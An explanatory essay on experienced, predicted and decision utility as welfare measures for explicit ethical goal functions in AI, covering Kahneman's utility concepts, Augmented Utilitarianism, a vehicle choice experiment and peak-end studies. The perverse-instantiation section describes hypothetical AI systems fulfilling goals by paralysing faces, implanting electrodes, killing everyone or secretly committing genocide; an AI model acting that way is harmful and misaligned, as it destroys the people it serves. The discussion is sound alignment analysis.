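# Experienced and predicted utility as welfare measures for ethical goal functions

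## What do experienced, predicted and decision utility mean?

Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is for the person who lives through it. Predicted utility is a belief, held beforehand, about how pleasant or unpleasant the experience will be. Both terms are used in the study of welfare in psychology, economics and philosophy, and they have also entered the design of artificial agents through a proposal to write down explicitly what such agents should aim at. *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) uses the term "ethical goal function" for an explicit numerical utility function that a society, or a body representing it, draws up to express its ethical standards. The agent uses this function to score each available action and choose the best.

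Many of those actions affect how people fare, and a designer who wants the scores to reflect this needs a way to measure it. Suppose an elderly man can no longer manage the stairs to his flat, and an agent that allocates housing must offer him either a ground-floor flat in the street where he has lived for forty years or a room in a care home near his daughter. Suppose also that everyone agrees, for now, that the better offer is the one that will leave him feeling better over the coming years. The agent cannot observe those feelings when it chooses, because they have not happened yet, and nobody will ever observe how he would have felt in the other home. The agent can use the man's own guess, a record of what he and people like him have chosen, or the recollections of people who moved last year. Each of these is evidence about his future feelings, but it is easy to mistake it for the feelings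 themselves.

### Five kinds of utility

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, supplied the vocabulary for keeping them apart. They start from the single moment. Instant utility is how pleasant or unpleasant a person's experience is at one point in time, and a researcher gets at it by asking the person there and then, or by reading physiological signs. (Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, wrote of the "intensity" of a pleasure, and instant utility corresponds to that.)

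People usually choose between episodes that last a while, such as an operation, a holiday or a place to live, rather than between single moments. An episode can also include experiences that come much later. One example in the paper is a safari in Kenya together with the later evenings of slides and storytelling. Total utility is the experienced utility of a whole episode, calculated by adding up instant utility over time. Remembered utility is the person's own judgement, afterwards, of how good or bad the episode was. The two can disagree. Someone may remember a pleasant fortnight as a bad holiday because it ended with a missed flight and a night on an airport floor, although nearly all of its hours were good. Total utility also depends on rules about how moments ought to count, which have to be defended, whereas remembered utility is a psychological fact about the person remembering.

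In the paper, predicted utility refers to beliefs about the experienced utility of outcomes. The definition doesn't require these beliefs to be about one's own experience, so the daughter's belief about how her father would feel in the care home is a predicted utility, as is his own.

Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, rather than a feeling the person reports or forecasts. An observer can infer it by watching the person choose between comparable things, or less directly, for instance by finding out how much the person would pay. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) based their function on such choices. They gave 89 Dutch university students a series of traffic dilemmas, asked them to choose what the vehicle should do, and fitted a statistical model to estimate how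 much each of six features, including physical harm and legality, influenced their choices. The resulting weights describe what the students would have a vehicle do, not how anybody felt.

Applied to the man who has to move, the terms come out as follows.

| Term | What it is in his case | Can the agent have it before it chooses? |
|---|---|---|
| Instant utility | How he feels at three o'clock on some Tuesday after the move | No |
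| Total utility | His instant utility, added up over his years in the new place | No |
| Remembered utility | His own verdict on those years, looking back | No, though people who have already moved can give theirs |
| Predicted utility | What he, or someone else, now expects those years to feel like | Yes |
| Decision utility | How strongly his choices favour one place over the other | Yes, if he has had comparable choices to make |

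So the agent must work from predictions and choices, in the hope that they match experience closely enough for the difference not to matter.

### The two toasters

Kahneman and colleagues open with a case, which they credit to Paul Romer, where that hope fails completely. A patient with profound amnesia has two toasters. The right one works normally, but the left one shocks him when he takes out the toast, and he gasps and jerks his hand away in pain. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he expects none from either toaster and is indifferent between them. His decision utility is therefore the same for both, even though his experienced utility is lower with the left one.

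Someone who saw only the record of the man's choices would notice nothing wrong. He is consistent, he does not enjoy shocks, and he acts sensibly on what he believes. An agent that learned his preferences by counting breakfasts might find about half of them on each side and conclude that it makes no difference to him which model it orders next. That is correct about his preferences, but they are based on his mistaken prediction that both breakfasts will be painless. Asking him would not reveal the mistake, since his answer would agree with his behaviour. When a person's predictions and choices match, he is acting on his beliefs, but those beliefs may still be false.

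Kahneman and colleagues defend using such an extreme case of amnesia by arguing that the gap between the amnesiac and everyone else may be smaller than people commonly assume. In experiments they review, most participants with ordinary memories chose to repeat the longer of two painful episodes because they remembered it as less bad, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more.

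They go on to ask whether preferences like the amnesiac's deserve respect, and their answer is more cautious than the example might suggest. They do not argue for overriding people. They reject one common argument against doing so, namely that people should be left alone because they generally know what is good for them. Better reasons for leaving people alone, in their view, are the value of freedom and the high risk that whoever holds coercive power will abuse it. (Those reasons have less force against an agent that simply orders the safe toaster for a man who does not mind which one he gets.)

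### How utility came to mean choice

In 1789, Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain, the "sovereign masters" that in his view both determine what people do and point out what they ought to do. Economists kept that usage through the nineteenth century and then gradually gave it up. In current economics and decision theory, the utility of an outcome is its weight in decisions. Economists infer it from what people choose and use it to explain what people choose.

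Kahneman and colleagues report two standard arguments for dropping experience. The first is that nobody can observe or measure it. The second is that nobody has to, because rational agents who wish to optimise their experience will do so, and their choices then provide all the necessary information about the utility of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives much the same history from the side of welfare economics. It explains that economists turned to choices because they are observable, while pleasures are inside people's heads and hard to measure, especially when comparing one person's with another's. From choices, economists could rank a person's preferences, construct a utility function for that person, and value the satisfaction of a preference in money.

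The two arguments are hard to reconcile, though, because if nobody can measure experience, nobody can check that rational people optimise it. Kahneman and colleagues similarly complain that once economists set experience aside, the claim that people maximise utility could no longer be tested and became an assumption for interpreting other facts. They also argue that experience can be measured, since pain is no more private than the loudness of a noise, which psychologists measure routinely.

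A second difficulty with the argument from rational choice is that it covers only people "who wish to do so", and people often wish for something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the examples of someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners and someone who would sacrifice his own life to save his child's. It also cites the economist Amartya Sen's suggestion that one ranking is not enough to represent a person's psychology. He proposes one ranking for narrow self-interest, another for self-interest that includes sympathy for others, and a third for commitments, which may require the person to act against even his broader self-interest. People can therefore pass up a better experience without making a mistake. An observer who sees only the choices cannot distinguish the donor who skips the dinner on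 purpose from the amnesiac at the left-hand toaster, who passes up a better experience by accident.

### Expected utility

Expected utility sounds like another name for predicted utility, and it is something else. It belongs to the theory of how to choose when one does not know which outcome will follow. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the act:

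EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here the sum runs over all the outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she stays dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it, she ends up either wet, worth 0, or dry with her hands free, worth 10, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. She should therefore take it. If dry but encumbered is instead worth 4, wet 2 and free 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The right choice thus depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their order. A utility function that represents these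 differences is cardinal, and Aliman and Kester intend ethical goal functions to be cardinal.

The formula does not specify what U measures. Bentham and his successors John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took it to be pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists typically mean preference, so one outcome has more utility than another for an agent just when the agent prefers it. The philosopher John Broome takes utility to measure how good outcomes objectively are. The arithmetic is the same on every reading, which makes the readings easy to confuse. A proof that an agent maximises expected utility does not show whether it maximises anyone's happiness. The preference reading also poses a problem for any function meant to serve a whole society. If Alice's scale is based on her preferences and Bob's on his, there is no clear sense in which her 10 equals his 10.

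In the example of the man and his stairs, the agent could be certain that he will get the ground-floor flat and still be badly wrong about what living there will be like for him. The probabilities in the formula account for doubt about what will happen, but they don't correct a mistaken U. A designer could split the outcome into "in the flat and content" and "in the flat and lonely" and give each a probability, but those probabilities would still come from someone's prediction of how he will feel.

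### From a prediction to a person's welfare

So far, the man's future feelings have represented his welfare by stipulation. Welfare, or well-being, is what is ultimately good for a person, rather than useful to him as a means. Philosophers usually divide theories of welfare into three kinds, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. According to hedonism, well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. According to desire theories, it consists in satisfying the person's desires. According to objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person in a way that cannot be reduced to pleasure or the satisfaction of desire.

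A designer who uses predicted utility to measure welfare in an ethical goal function therefore takes two steps, either of which can go wrong.

Researchers can test how well predicted utility matches experienced utility by comparing what people expected with what they later report. In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester (2019) accept that relying on predictions is risky, because people fail to predict accurately how much they will appreciate future situations. In its most basic form, their framework for writing ethical goal functions still relies on predicted utility, because nobody can measure the instant utility of an outcome that has not happened yet.

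Measuring an experience does not settle what it implies about welfare. A hedonist equates welfare with the quality of experience, but for everyone else the two may differ considerably. Despite their interest in Bentham, Kahneman and colleagues do not assume hedonism here. They restrict their analysis to situations in which "a separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility a relevant criterion. They add that this set leaves out some human outcomes but "is certainly not empty". The toasters belong to it, since nobody supposes that the shock does the patient some good that he fails to feel. The choice of a home is less clear. The man may correctly predict that he would be more cheerful near his daughter and still want to stay in his own street. Better forecasts of how he would feel will not tell the agent which home to offer him.

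## What is an ethical goal function, and why does it rely on predictions?

Somebody has to tell the agent that allocates housing what counts as a good offer. Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018) argue in *Telling autonomous systems what to do* that nobody can write a procedure in advance for every failure and surprise, because there are too many combinations of situation and action. They propose that the machine handle the unexpected itself while people supply a goal function, which specifies the utility of every possible outcome of the machine's actions. The goal function includes rules, norms, constraints and moral values.

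That proposal leaves open where the numbers come from. Aliman and Kester treat this as a question of government in *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations*. They argue that advanced AI forces a society to state its ethical conceptions in quantities that a machine can process, and that a society may improve its ethics by doing so. They prefer to write the function out, drawing on what neuroscience and psychology have found about moral judgement, whereas many researchers have the machine learn people's values from their behaviour or feedback. Writing the function out also lets one group of people answer for the goals and another for how well the machine pursues them.

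### The argument for using predictions

Aliman and Kester proposed Augmented Utilitarianism in 2019 as a framework for writing ethical goal functions. Society itself chooses the final goal, and they give well-being as an example of a reasonable one. They then reason from well-being to people's predictions.

An observer can infer decision utility from the plentiful records of what people choose. This might be enough if people already acted to optimise their own well-being, but they have many cognitive biases, so the inferred utility may not reflect how they experience the outcomes. Experienced utility does not exist yet when the agent has to choose. Aliman and Kester therefore conclude that a goal function "in its most basic implementation" could rely on predicted utility. Because predictions are distorted too, they also suggest letting people rate simulated futures.

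The conclusion is weaker than it looks because, if biases make choices unreliable evidence, they also give us reason to distrust predictions. People often choose based on what they predict, and the amnesiac with the two toasters chose badly because he predicted badly. Asking people for predictions removes the effects of habit, lack of money and anything else that comes between a forecast and a decision, but it doesn't remove errors in the forecast. A researcher could also predict the elderly man's future contentment from the recorded moments of people who have already moved, rather than asking him to predict it.

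### Perverse instantiation

Even with accurate forecasts, a goal function could be unsafe to maximise. One risk is perverse instantiation, in which an agent fulfils a goal as stated but in a way that nobody intended. Aliman and Kester cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines a machine with the goal "make us smile" that paralyses people's facial muscles into constant smiles, and another that makes us happy by putting electrodes into the pleasure centres of our brains. They also cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who imagines a machine that makes all people happy by killing everybody, which leaves nobody unhappy.

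Aliman and Kester attribute part of this problem to the wording of the goal. "Happiness" is ambiguous, and psychologists have constructs that are harder to satisfy with a trick. One of these, PERMA, has five measurable elements: positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. A man with an electrode in his brain might score well on positive emotions but badly on most of the others.

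Aliman and Kester argue that better wording does not remove the danger. Suppose the goal is that all people flourish, in the full psychological sense. An agent could still kill everybody, or carry out a secret genocide until the few people left, who know nothing about it, all flourish. Aliman and Kester attribute this problem to what they call the perspectival fallacy of utility assignment. The people who write the function score outcomes as if they were remote observers, and count only the well-being of whoever will be alive later. But they judge the agent's plan from their own point of view, and find it perverse. Aliman and Kester want the function to include the horror these people feel at the plan.

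Aliman and Kester find the same fallacy in population ethics, which deals with choices that affect how many people will exist. Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of their members' welfare. Suppose an excellent life is worth 90 points and a barely acceptable one is worth 1. Then 10 billion people with excellent lives total 900 billion points, while 10,000 billion people with barely acceptable lives total 10,000 billion, so the enormous population ranks higher. Most people recoil from this result, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Aliman and Kester reply that this reaction is a fact about the people doing the ranking and should be included in it. Evaluators who already lived in an enormous population might find it repugnant to prefer the small one, since getting there could involve a dying-out or a genocide.

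The diagnosis fits some of their cases better than others. A function that adds up flourishing gives an empty world a score of zero, so an agent that maximises the sum has no reason to kill people who are flourishing. Killing everybody satisfies the goal only if the designer wrote it as a condition on whoever exists, and a designer can correct that mistake without considering how horrified people would be. Likewise, a function that scores what happens on the way to an outcome can count the victims of the genocide. The better reason to include people's reactions is that designers won't think of every such mistake, and someone who looks at the plan may notice one they missed.

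### From outcomes to transitions

A classical utilitarian function has the form U(s'), where s' is the state of the world after the action. If the elderly man ends up in the care home, U(s') gives the same number whether he picked the room himself or a court sent him there, as long as everything afterwards is the same. But people care about who acts and what the action is, as well as how things turn out. Aliman and Kester draw on the theory of dyadic morality, by the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray. It holds that people judge an act to be more immoral the more they perceive an intentional agent as damaging a vulnerable patient (whoever is on the receiving end). People may therefore disagree about what counts as damage.

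Aliman and Kester therefore replace U(s') with U_x(s, a, s'), where s is the state before the action, a is the action and x is the person who evaluates the whole transition. Adding s and a lets the function distinguish the court order from the free choice, and adding x makes the score depend on who is judging. They want this detail partly for security. They think a goal function has to model human ethical intuitions, and that if it leaves out something people react to, an attacker can construct a case that scores acceptably but that most people would find unethical.

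They then spell out where the evaluator's score comes from, in their equation (1), which is easier to read in two steps:

M_x = m_x((s, a, s'), B_x, P_x, E_x)

U_x(s, a, s') = v_x(M_x)

The evaluator x considers a transition, perhaps by watching a short film of the man's move. B_x stands for signals from inside x's body, which x feels as pleasant or unpleasant, and calm or agitated. P_x is x's prior experience, and E_x is what x's senses take in from the surroundings. The function m_x combines these into a mental state, M_x, and v_x converts M_x into a number that expresses how ethically desirable x finds the transition. Aliman and Kester specify little about v_x, describing it only as a scientifically determined transformation that x chooses. For simplicity, they assume that B_x, P_x and E_x stay constant while x assigns the score, though all three change over time. A daughter who rates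 the move just after visiting a badly run care home may well score it differently than she would have a week earlier.

### A society of two

A whole population cannot watch a film of every possible transition. For practical use, Aliman and Kester suggest an approximation, in which people say in general what matters to them and how much. This is their equation (2), in slightly simplified notation:

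U_Total(s, a, s') = Σ_n Σ_i w_i^n × f_i^n(C_i)

The outer sum runs over the members n of the society, and the inner sum runs over clusters C_i of measurable parameters. (The raised n is a label, not a power.) Parameters that vary together share a cluster, and an independent parameter has its own. The form function f_i^n gives the shape of person n's preference. It is a straight line if every extra unit counts the same and concave if the early units count most. The weight w_i^n is the share of person n's vote that goes to cluster i, and each person's weights add up to 1. Laws can be included as constraints on the function. The members have to agree on which parameters to admit, how to aggregate them and how to check the result, but they don't have to agree on the weights.

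In an invented example, a society consists of the elderly man and his daughter. It uses two parameters, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how much company he has and how much of his day he controls. The father gives company a weight of 0.3 and independence a weight of 0.7, with a linear form function for each. His daughter gives company 0.8 and independence 0.2. She thinks the first few visits matter most, so her form function for company is a square root.

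| | Ground-floor flat | Care home |
|---|---|---|
| Company, C_1 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Independence, C_2 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Father's score | 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.705 | 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.523 |
| Daughter's score | 0.8 × √0.25 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.580 | 0.8 × √0.81 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.800 |
| U_Total | 1.285 | 1.323 |

The agent offers him the care home. If he had given independence a weight of 0.8 and company a weight of 0.2, the flat would have scored higher, at 1.350 to 1.282.

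The total in this example depends on predictions, even though nobody has forecast how the father will feel in either place. Aliman and Kester intend the weights to express what each person considers relevant to well-being. The father's weight of 0.7 therefore contains a general prediction about what will make his life go well, and if he overrates independence, the flat will score too high. The agent also needs a forecast of how much company the father would have in each place.

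His daughter has as much say as he does, although he is the one who will live there. This equality depends on their form functions having the same scale, from 0 to 1. If hers ran from 0 to 10, her preference would determine the choice whatever weights he chose.

### Approval and welfare

U_x in equation (1) is not a predicted utility, because a person can expect to enjoy an outcome and still think it wrong to bring it about.

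Suppose a hundred neighbours watch the film of the old man leaving the street where he has lived for forty years. It makes them sad, so they give the move a low score. Within a few months he may be more cheerful than he has been for years, but this affects their scores only as far as they imagine it. A function that adds up these scores measures what the neighbours approve of. It matches the man's welfare only if they correctly foresee how he will fare and approve of what is good for him.

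The same problem affects the population example. Aliman and Kester think it right that evaluators in a small population and evaluators in an enormous one might rank the two populations in opposite orders. Part of the difference comes from how one population would change into the other, since a dying-out is bad for those who die. But how well off people are in each population doesn't depend on who does the ranking, so any part of the difference that comes only from the evaluators' mental states cannot reflect it.

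The best reply is that Augmented Utilitarianism doesn't promise to measure welfare. Aliman and Kester call it non-normative and offer it as a way to identify what a society should want an agent to do "if this society wants to maximize expected utility". The society decides what that utility measures. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) describe the framework as an "empty structured scaffold", which users fill with moral parameters they choose. They also point out that what people think they ought to do can differ from what they want an AI to do. A designer who must build a machine that people will accept has good reason to measure approval. A society might reasonably refuse to let a machine make its members happier by means they detest.

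This argument defends the framework better for a society that wants its approval measured than for one that has chosen well-being, the goal Aliman and Kester use as their example. By their own conditional, a society that has chosen well-being should want whatever best promotes it, and its members' reactions to a described scenario are at most a proxy for that.

Aliman and Kester do have a safeguard, which they call a socio-technological feedback loop. They think any moral view may turn out to be wrong, so a society can start from a reasonable function without proving it correct, as long as it keeps revising it. The society would renew the function at regular intervals, much as it holds elections, and check the results against a measure chosen beforehand. If the measure is well-being, these checks can expose mistakes such as the father's overrating of independence. But Aliman and Kester also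 list satisfaction with AI systems as a possible measure, and a society that used it would be checking one kind of approval against another. Even with a good measure of well-being, the society would learn only how the father fares in the home he was given. To find out whether the flat would have been better, it would need to compare him with enough similar people who moved to flats.

### The first function fitted to data

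For some years the proposal contained no numbers. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024) described a method for eliciting the moral attributes that an explicit goal function for vehicles would need, in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*. In December 2025, Gros and colleagues published a choice experiment that they present as the first empirical version.

Of the 89 participants, 78% were students. Gros and colleagues excluded two people after attention checks. Each participant completed 24 choice tasks from a pool of 30. Each task described two possible actions in words and included a status quo option, in which the vehicle takes no action. The six attributes were physical harm, psychological harm, how responsible the person at risk was for the danger, how much of a full life that person had already had ("fair innings"), the legality of the vehicle's action, and environmental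 harm.

To turn the choices into weights, Gros and colleagues used a multinomial logit model. The utility of each action is the sum of the weights for its attribute levels, plus a constant, and the probability that somebody chooses action A is

P(A) = exp(U_A) / (exp(U_A) + exp(U_B) + exp(U_0))

where U_0 is the utility of the status quo option. Only differences between utilities matter here. Gros and colleagues estimated one set of weights for critical tasks, in which somebody suffers a severe injury or dies, and another for non-critical tasks, in which nobody suffers more than a minor injury. Some of their estimates follow.

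| Attribute level | Weight, critical | Weight, non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| No physical harm | – | 1.09 |
| Severe injury | 0.45 | – |
| Death | −0.70 | – |
| Severe psychological trauma | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| The person bore no responsibility | −1.89 | −0.72 |
| The person is a child | −1.30 | −0.80 |
| Severe traffic violation by the vehicle | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| High environmental harm | −0.60 | −1.00 |

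In critical tasks, the weights for severe injury and death differ by 1.15. If two actions are otherwise alike, the model predicts that participants choose the injury about three times as often as the death (exp(1.15) ≈ 3.2). A severe violation, such as running a red light, is weighted 1.87 lower than a fully legal manoeuvre. Taken literally, these weights favour killing somebody legally over running a red light and leaving somebody disabled. Participants are unlikely to have meant this, since in follow-up questions all of them said that physical harm should always count, and 21% said that legality never should. Many of the estimates were also strongly correlated, so the individual weights are not very reliable. Gros and colleagues dropped or merged several of them before testing how well the model predicts.

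In that test, the simplified model correctly predicted 63.8% of choices held back from the fitting, averaged over five rounds. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because Gros and colleagues left out the 3.4% of responses in which participants chose the third option, the status quo. The model never predicts that option, so counting those responses as errors would lower its accuracy to about 61.6%. The participants also disagreed a good deal. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Aliman and Kester's U_x was meant to preserve such differences between evaluators, but a single set of weights for everybody averages them away.

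The most important rule in the finished function is that if one action would lead to a critical outcome and the other to a non-critical one, the function picks the non-critical one regardless of any other attribute. Gros and colleagues adopted this rule because physical harm had dominated the choices in a pilot study with ten participants, not because of these weights. The main experiment did not test the rule, because no task set a critical outcome against a non-critical one.

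The function rests on decision utility rather than predicted or experienced utility, because the participants made choices and did not predict or report how such a crash feels. This decision utility is unusual because they were choosing for strangers and had nothing at stake themselves. Severe trauma's weight of −1.54 reflects how strongly they chose to avoid causing it. The weight would be the same even if people recovered from trauma much faster than the participants supposed. To apply the weight on the road, however, the vehicle must predict how much psychological harm each action would cause.

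The experiment relies on choices, which Aliman and Kester doubted as evidence because they may not reveal what people experience. Gros and colleagues favour choices because people often struggle to articulate their preferences, so asking them directly may be less accurate. Both views can be right, because how an outcome feels and what people want a vehicle to do are different questions. The experiment therefore does not test whether a goal function can capture well-being through predictions. Gros and colleagues next plan to show people simulated decisions, with the reasons for them, and ask whether these match their ethical expectations. The answers, which would again measure approval, would go into a version of the feedback loop that covers governance, design, development and operation.

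In the dissertation *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, Gros (2026) proposes the goal function for a hybrid system that combines explicit symbolic reasoning with learning from data. The proposal comes in the seventh chapter, after studies that tested the attributes with users. Gros cautiously illustrates how Augmented Utilitarianism "could" guide vehicles and outlines how the attributes "might" be built in. Gros describes the framework as treating harm as an experience involving an agent, an action and a vulnerable patient, but the goal function comes from choice experiments, in which people weigh such harms without experiencing them.

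## How is experienced utility measured and added up?

Checking a prediction against experience requires a record of how the experience felt, and a complete record would be very long. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, estimate that a waking day has about 20,000 moments, using the common figure of up to three seconds per moment. A researcher therefore needs a reliable measurement of a single moment and a rule for combining thousands of such measurements.

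### Recording the moments

Continuous ratings give the densest records. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) had students adjust a sliding knob to match their feelings as they watched short films. The knob controlled a row of fifteen lights: seven green for degrees of good feeling, seven red for degrees of bad feeling, and a yellow one in the middle for neutral. A computer recorded the position every second. This method produces a nearly continuous curve of instant utility, but only for episodes during which someone can keep working a knob.

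Rating an experience might also change how people judge it afterwards. Kahneman and colleagues cite several studies in which rating made little or no difference to later judgements, but in the experiments in *Combining Experiences Over Time*, continuous reporting did influence them.

To measure experienced utility in ordinary life, researchers use experience sampling. Participants carry a small computer that prompts them at random moments of the waking day to report what they are doing and how they feel. Because the moments are random, researchers can estimate how much of their time people spend in each state. The prompts can miss a dreadful 15 minutes, so the method works better for a large group than for one person's day. It is also demanding, and the people who tolerate it may not be typical.

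The day reconstruction method is cheaper. Participants divide the previous day into episodes and record when each began and ended, what they were doing, who was there, and how strongly they felt each of several emotions on a scale from 0 to 6. Kahneman and Riis describe a study of 1,018 working women in Texas, in which mean enjoyment was 4.68 when the women were socialising with friends, 2.97 when commuting alone and 2.15 when dealing only with their boss.

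This method relies on memory, which the other methods were meant to avoid. Its defenders reply that people remember specific, recent episodes fairly accurately, and that the Texas ratings had the same overall distribution and the same rise and fall through the day as earlier experience-sampling results. This match is good evidence about groups, but it does not show that any particular woman remembered her day correctly.

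Physiological signs can be measured without asking people questions. Researchers have used small changes in facial expression and recordings of electrical activity at the front of the brain, where the difference between the left and right sides tracks the balance of good and bad feeling. Kahneman and Riis considered this brain measure the most promising because it does not depend on how a language or culture describes feelings, but when they wrote, it worked only in a laboratory. Researchers also have to establish that such a signal tracks feeling at all, which ultimately means comparing it with what people report or do.

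Most surveys of well-being instead ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, argued that people make this judgement using rules of thumb that have their own biases. In the Texas study, the women's overall evaluations of their lives correlated only 0.38 with their feelings on the day they described. A correlation near 1 would be unlikely because one day is a small sample of a life, but some circumstances also affected the two measures differently. Income correlated 0.20 with life satisfaction and 0.05 with enjoyment over the day. Divorced women were slightly less satisfied than married women but reported slightly better moods.

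Kahneman once treated such judgements as merely flawed measurements of experience. He gave up that view in his work with Riis because people act on their evaluations and care deeply about the story of their lives. Whether experience or evaluation is the better guide to welfare, an agent cannot substitute one for the other without checking that they agree in the case at hand.

### Adding the moments together

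In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that continuously traced a person's pleasure as a curve. He took the quantity of happiness between two points in time to be the area under the curve. Kahneman and colleagues work out what someone has to assume for this to be right. They suppose that a complete record of instant utility is available for each episode, and they state four axioms about how the total utilities of episodes compare:

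1. Neutral time counts for nothing. Adding a period that feels neither good nor bad leaves an episode's total utility unchanged. This rules out averaging: an hour at +6 followed by an hour at 0 averages only 3, although the good hour was as good as ever.
2. A better moment never makes the whole worse. This rules out scoring an episode by how much it improves, because a pleasanter start would then count against it.
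3. Parts keep their value in any company. If one period has a higher total utility than another, substituting it improves any longer sequence, whatever comes before or after. This rules out extra credit for a good decade that follows a bad one rather than preceding it.
4. Equal steps count equally. If two episodes each gain the same amount of instant utility for the same length of time, their order does not change. This rules out giving more weight to relief from 9 to 8 on a pain scale than to relief from 2 to 1.

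Anyone who accepts the first three must rank episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t, the integral runs over the length of the episode, and v is some function that never decreases and gives 0 for a neutral moment. (The proof also needs technical conditions, chiefly that the ranking is complete and has no sudden jumps.)

The proof starts by cutting an episode into equal slices. Since the value of each part doesn't depend on the other parts, the value of the whole must be a sum of values for the slices. Since neutral time adds nothing, a slice at a given utility level has the same value wherever it falls, so the same function v gives the value of every slice. As the slices get thinner, the sum becomes the integral of v(u(t)) over time. If equal steps in utility also count equally, v is linear, and total utility ranks episodes by ∫ u(t) dt.

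Whether v is a straight line can change which of two pains counts as worse. Suppose one treatment causes pain of 8 for an hour and another causes pain of 3 for three hours. By plain area, the totals are −8 and −9, so the long, mild pain is worse. If v squares the pain, the totals are −64 and −27, so the short, severe pain is much worse. Both versions satisfy the first three axioms, so someone has to judge how many hours of mild pain are as bad as one hour of severe pain, or show that the steps on the rating scale are equal.

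Kahneman and Riis think researchers can usually avoid the problem. If, for every level of the scale, people in one home spend at least as much of their time at or above that level as people in another, they are better off whatever v is. The choice of v affects which home ranks higher only when neither home meets this condition, and Kahneman and Riis regard such cases as rare. They may be less rare when one option offers steady days and the other a mixture of very good and very bad ones.

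The theory also gives an hour the same weight whenever it occurs. Economists commonly allow people to discount the future, since near outcomes matter more to someone making a decision. Kahneman and colleagues reply that total utility is not assessed from any particular date. Their rule counts the later harm from a self-destructive habit in full, and they recommend it both as personal prudence and as a principle for social planners.

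### What memory does instead

If people's memories added up moments in this way, a researcher could ask people afterwards instead of recording their experience moment by moment. In an early experiment that Fredrickson and Kahneman report, participants read another person's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes during an unpleasant episode, and judged how bad the whole episode had been. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less bad than 2, 5, 8, although it contained the same discomfort plus five more minutes of it.

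A simple rule predicts this result. According to the peak-end rule, people remember an episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one. The contrast is sharper if the longer episode tapers off further:

| | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of ratings | 15 | 21 |
| Peak-end average | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 | (8 + 2) / 2 = 5 |

The longer episode contains more discomfort, but the peak-end rule predicts that people will remember it as milder. The rule also breaks the axiom about neutral time, because adding a neutral rating of 0 to the end of the ratings 2, 5, 8 cuts the peak-end average from 8 to 4.

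The rule also implies duration neglect, which means that the length of an episode has little or no effect of its own on how people remember it. Fredrickson and Kahneman tested this with pleasant and unpleasant films, such as one of penguins diving off a glacier and a medical film of an amputation. Each of the 32 students saw some films in a short version and others in a version about three times as long. For the unpleasant films, the area under the curve more than tripled in the longer versions, because the students also felt worse as a film went on. Their overall ratings of displeasure rose only from 55 to 65 on a 100-point line. A rating of 55 cannot triple on such a line, so this comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive. After adjusting for peak and end, the study found almost no correlation between duration and the overall ratings, at −0.02 for unpleasant films and 0.06 for pleasant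 ones.

In a second experiment, 96 other students ranked the films for use in a future videotape. Students who ranked the unpleasant films from memory placed the long versions about half a place worse, out of eight places. Students who had known about the task beforehand placed them a full place worse. Duration therefore mattered a little, though far less than adding up moments would require. Kahneman and colleagues later overstated this result when they described the rankings as entirely unaffected by duration.

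A study of colonoscopy patients in a Toronto hospital found similar results. Patients reported their discomfort every minute during the procedure, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, and later rated the "total amount of pain experienced". This rating correlated 0.67 with the peak-end average but only 0.03 with duration, although the procedures varied widely in length around a mean of 23 minutes.

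In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) then tried to change what patients remembered. They randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end. The extra minutes were uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. On a scale from 0 to 10, pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 in the prolonged group and 2.5 in the ordinary group. Afterwards, the prolonged group rated the discomfort of the whole procedure 4.4 out of 10, and the ordinary group rated it 4.9.

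The trial does not directly show that the patients with more favorable memories had suffered more. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives about 97 for the prolonged group (3.5 × 27.6 minutes) and 99 for the ordinary group (3.7 × 26.8 minutes). The prolonged group reported slightly less pain early on, a difference well within chance. The argument that the extra time added pain rests on the trial's design, since leaving the instrument in place cannot have reduced the pain that came before.

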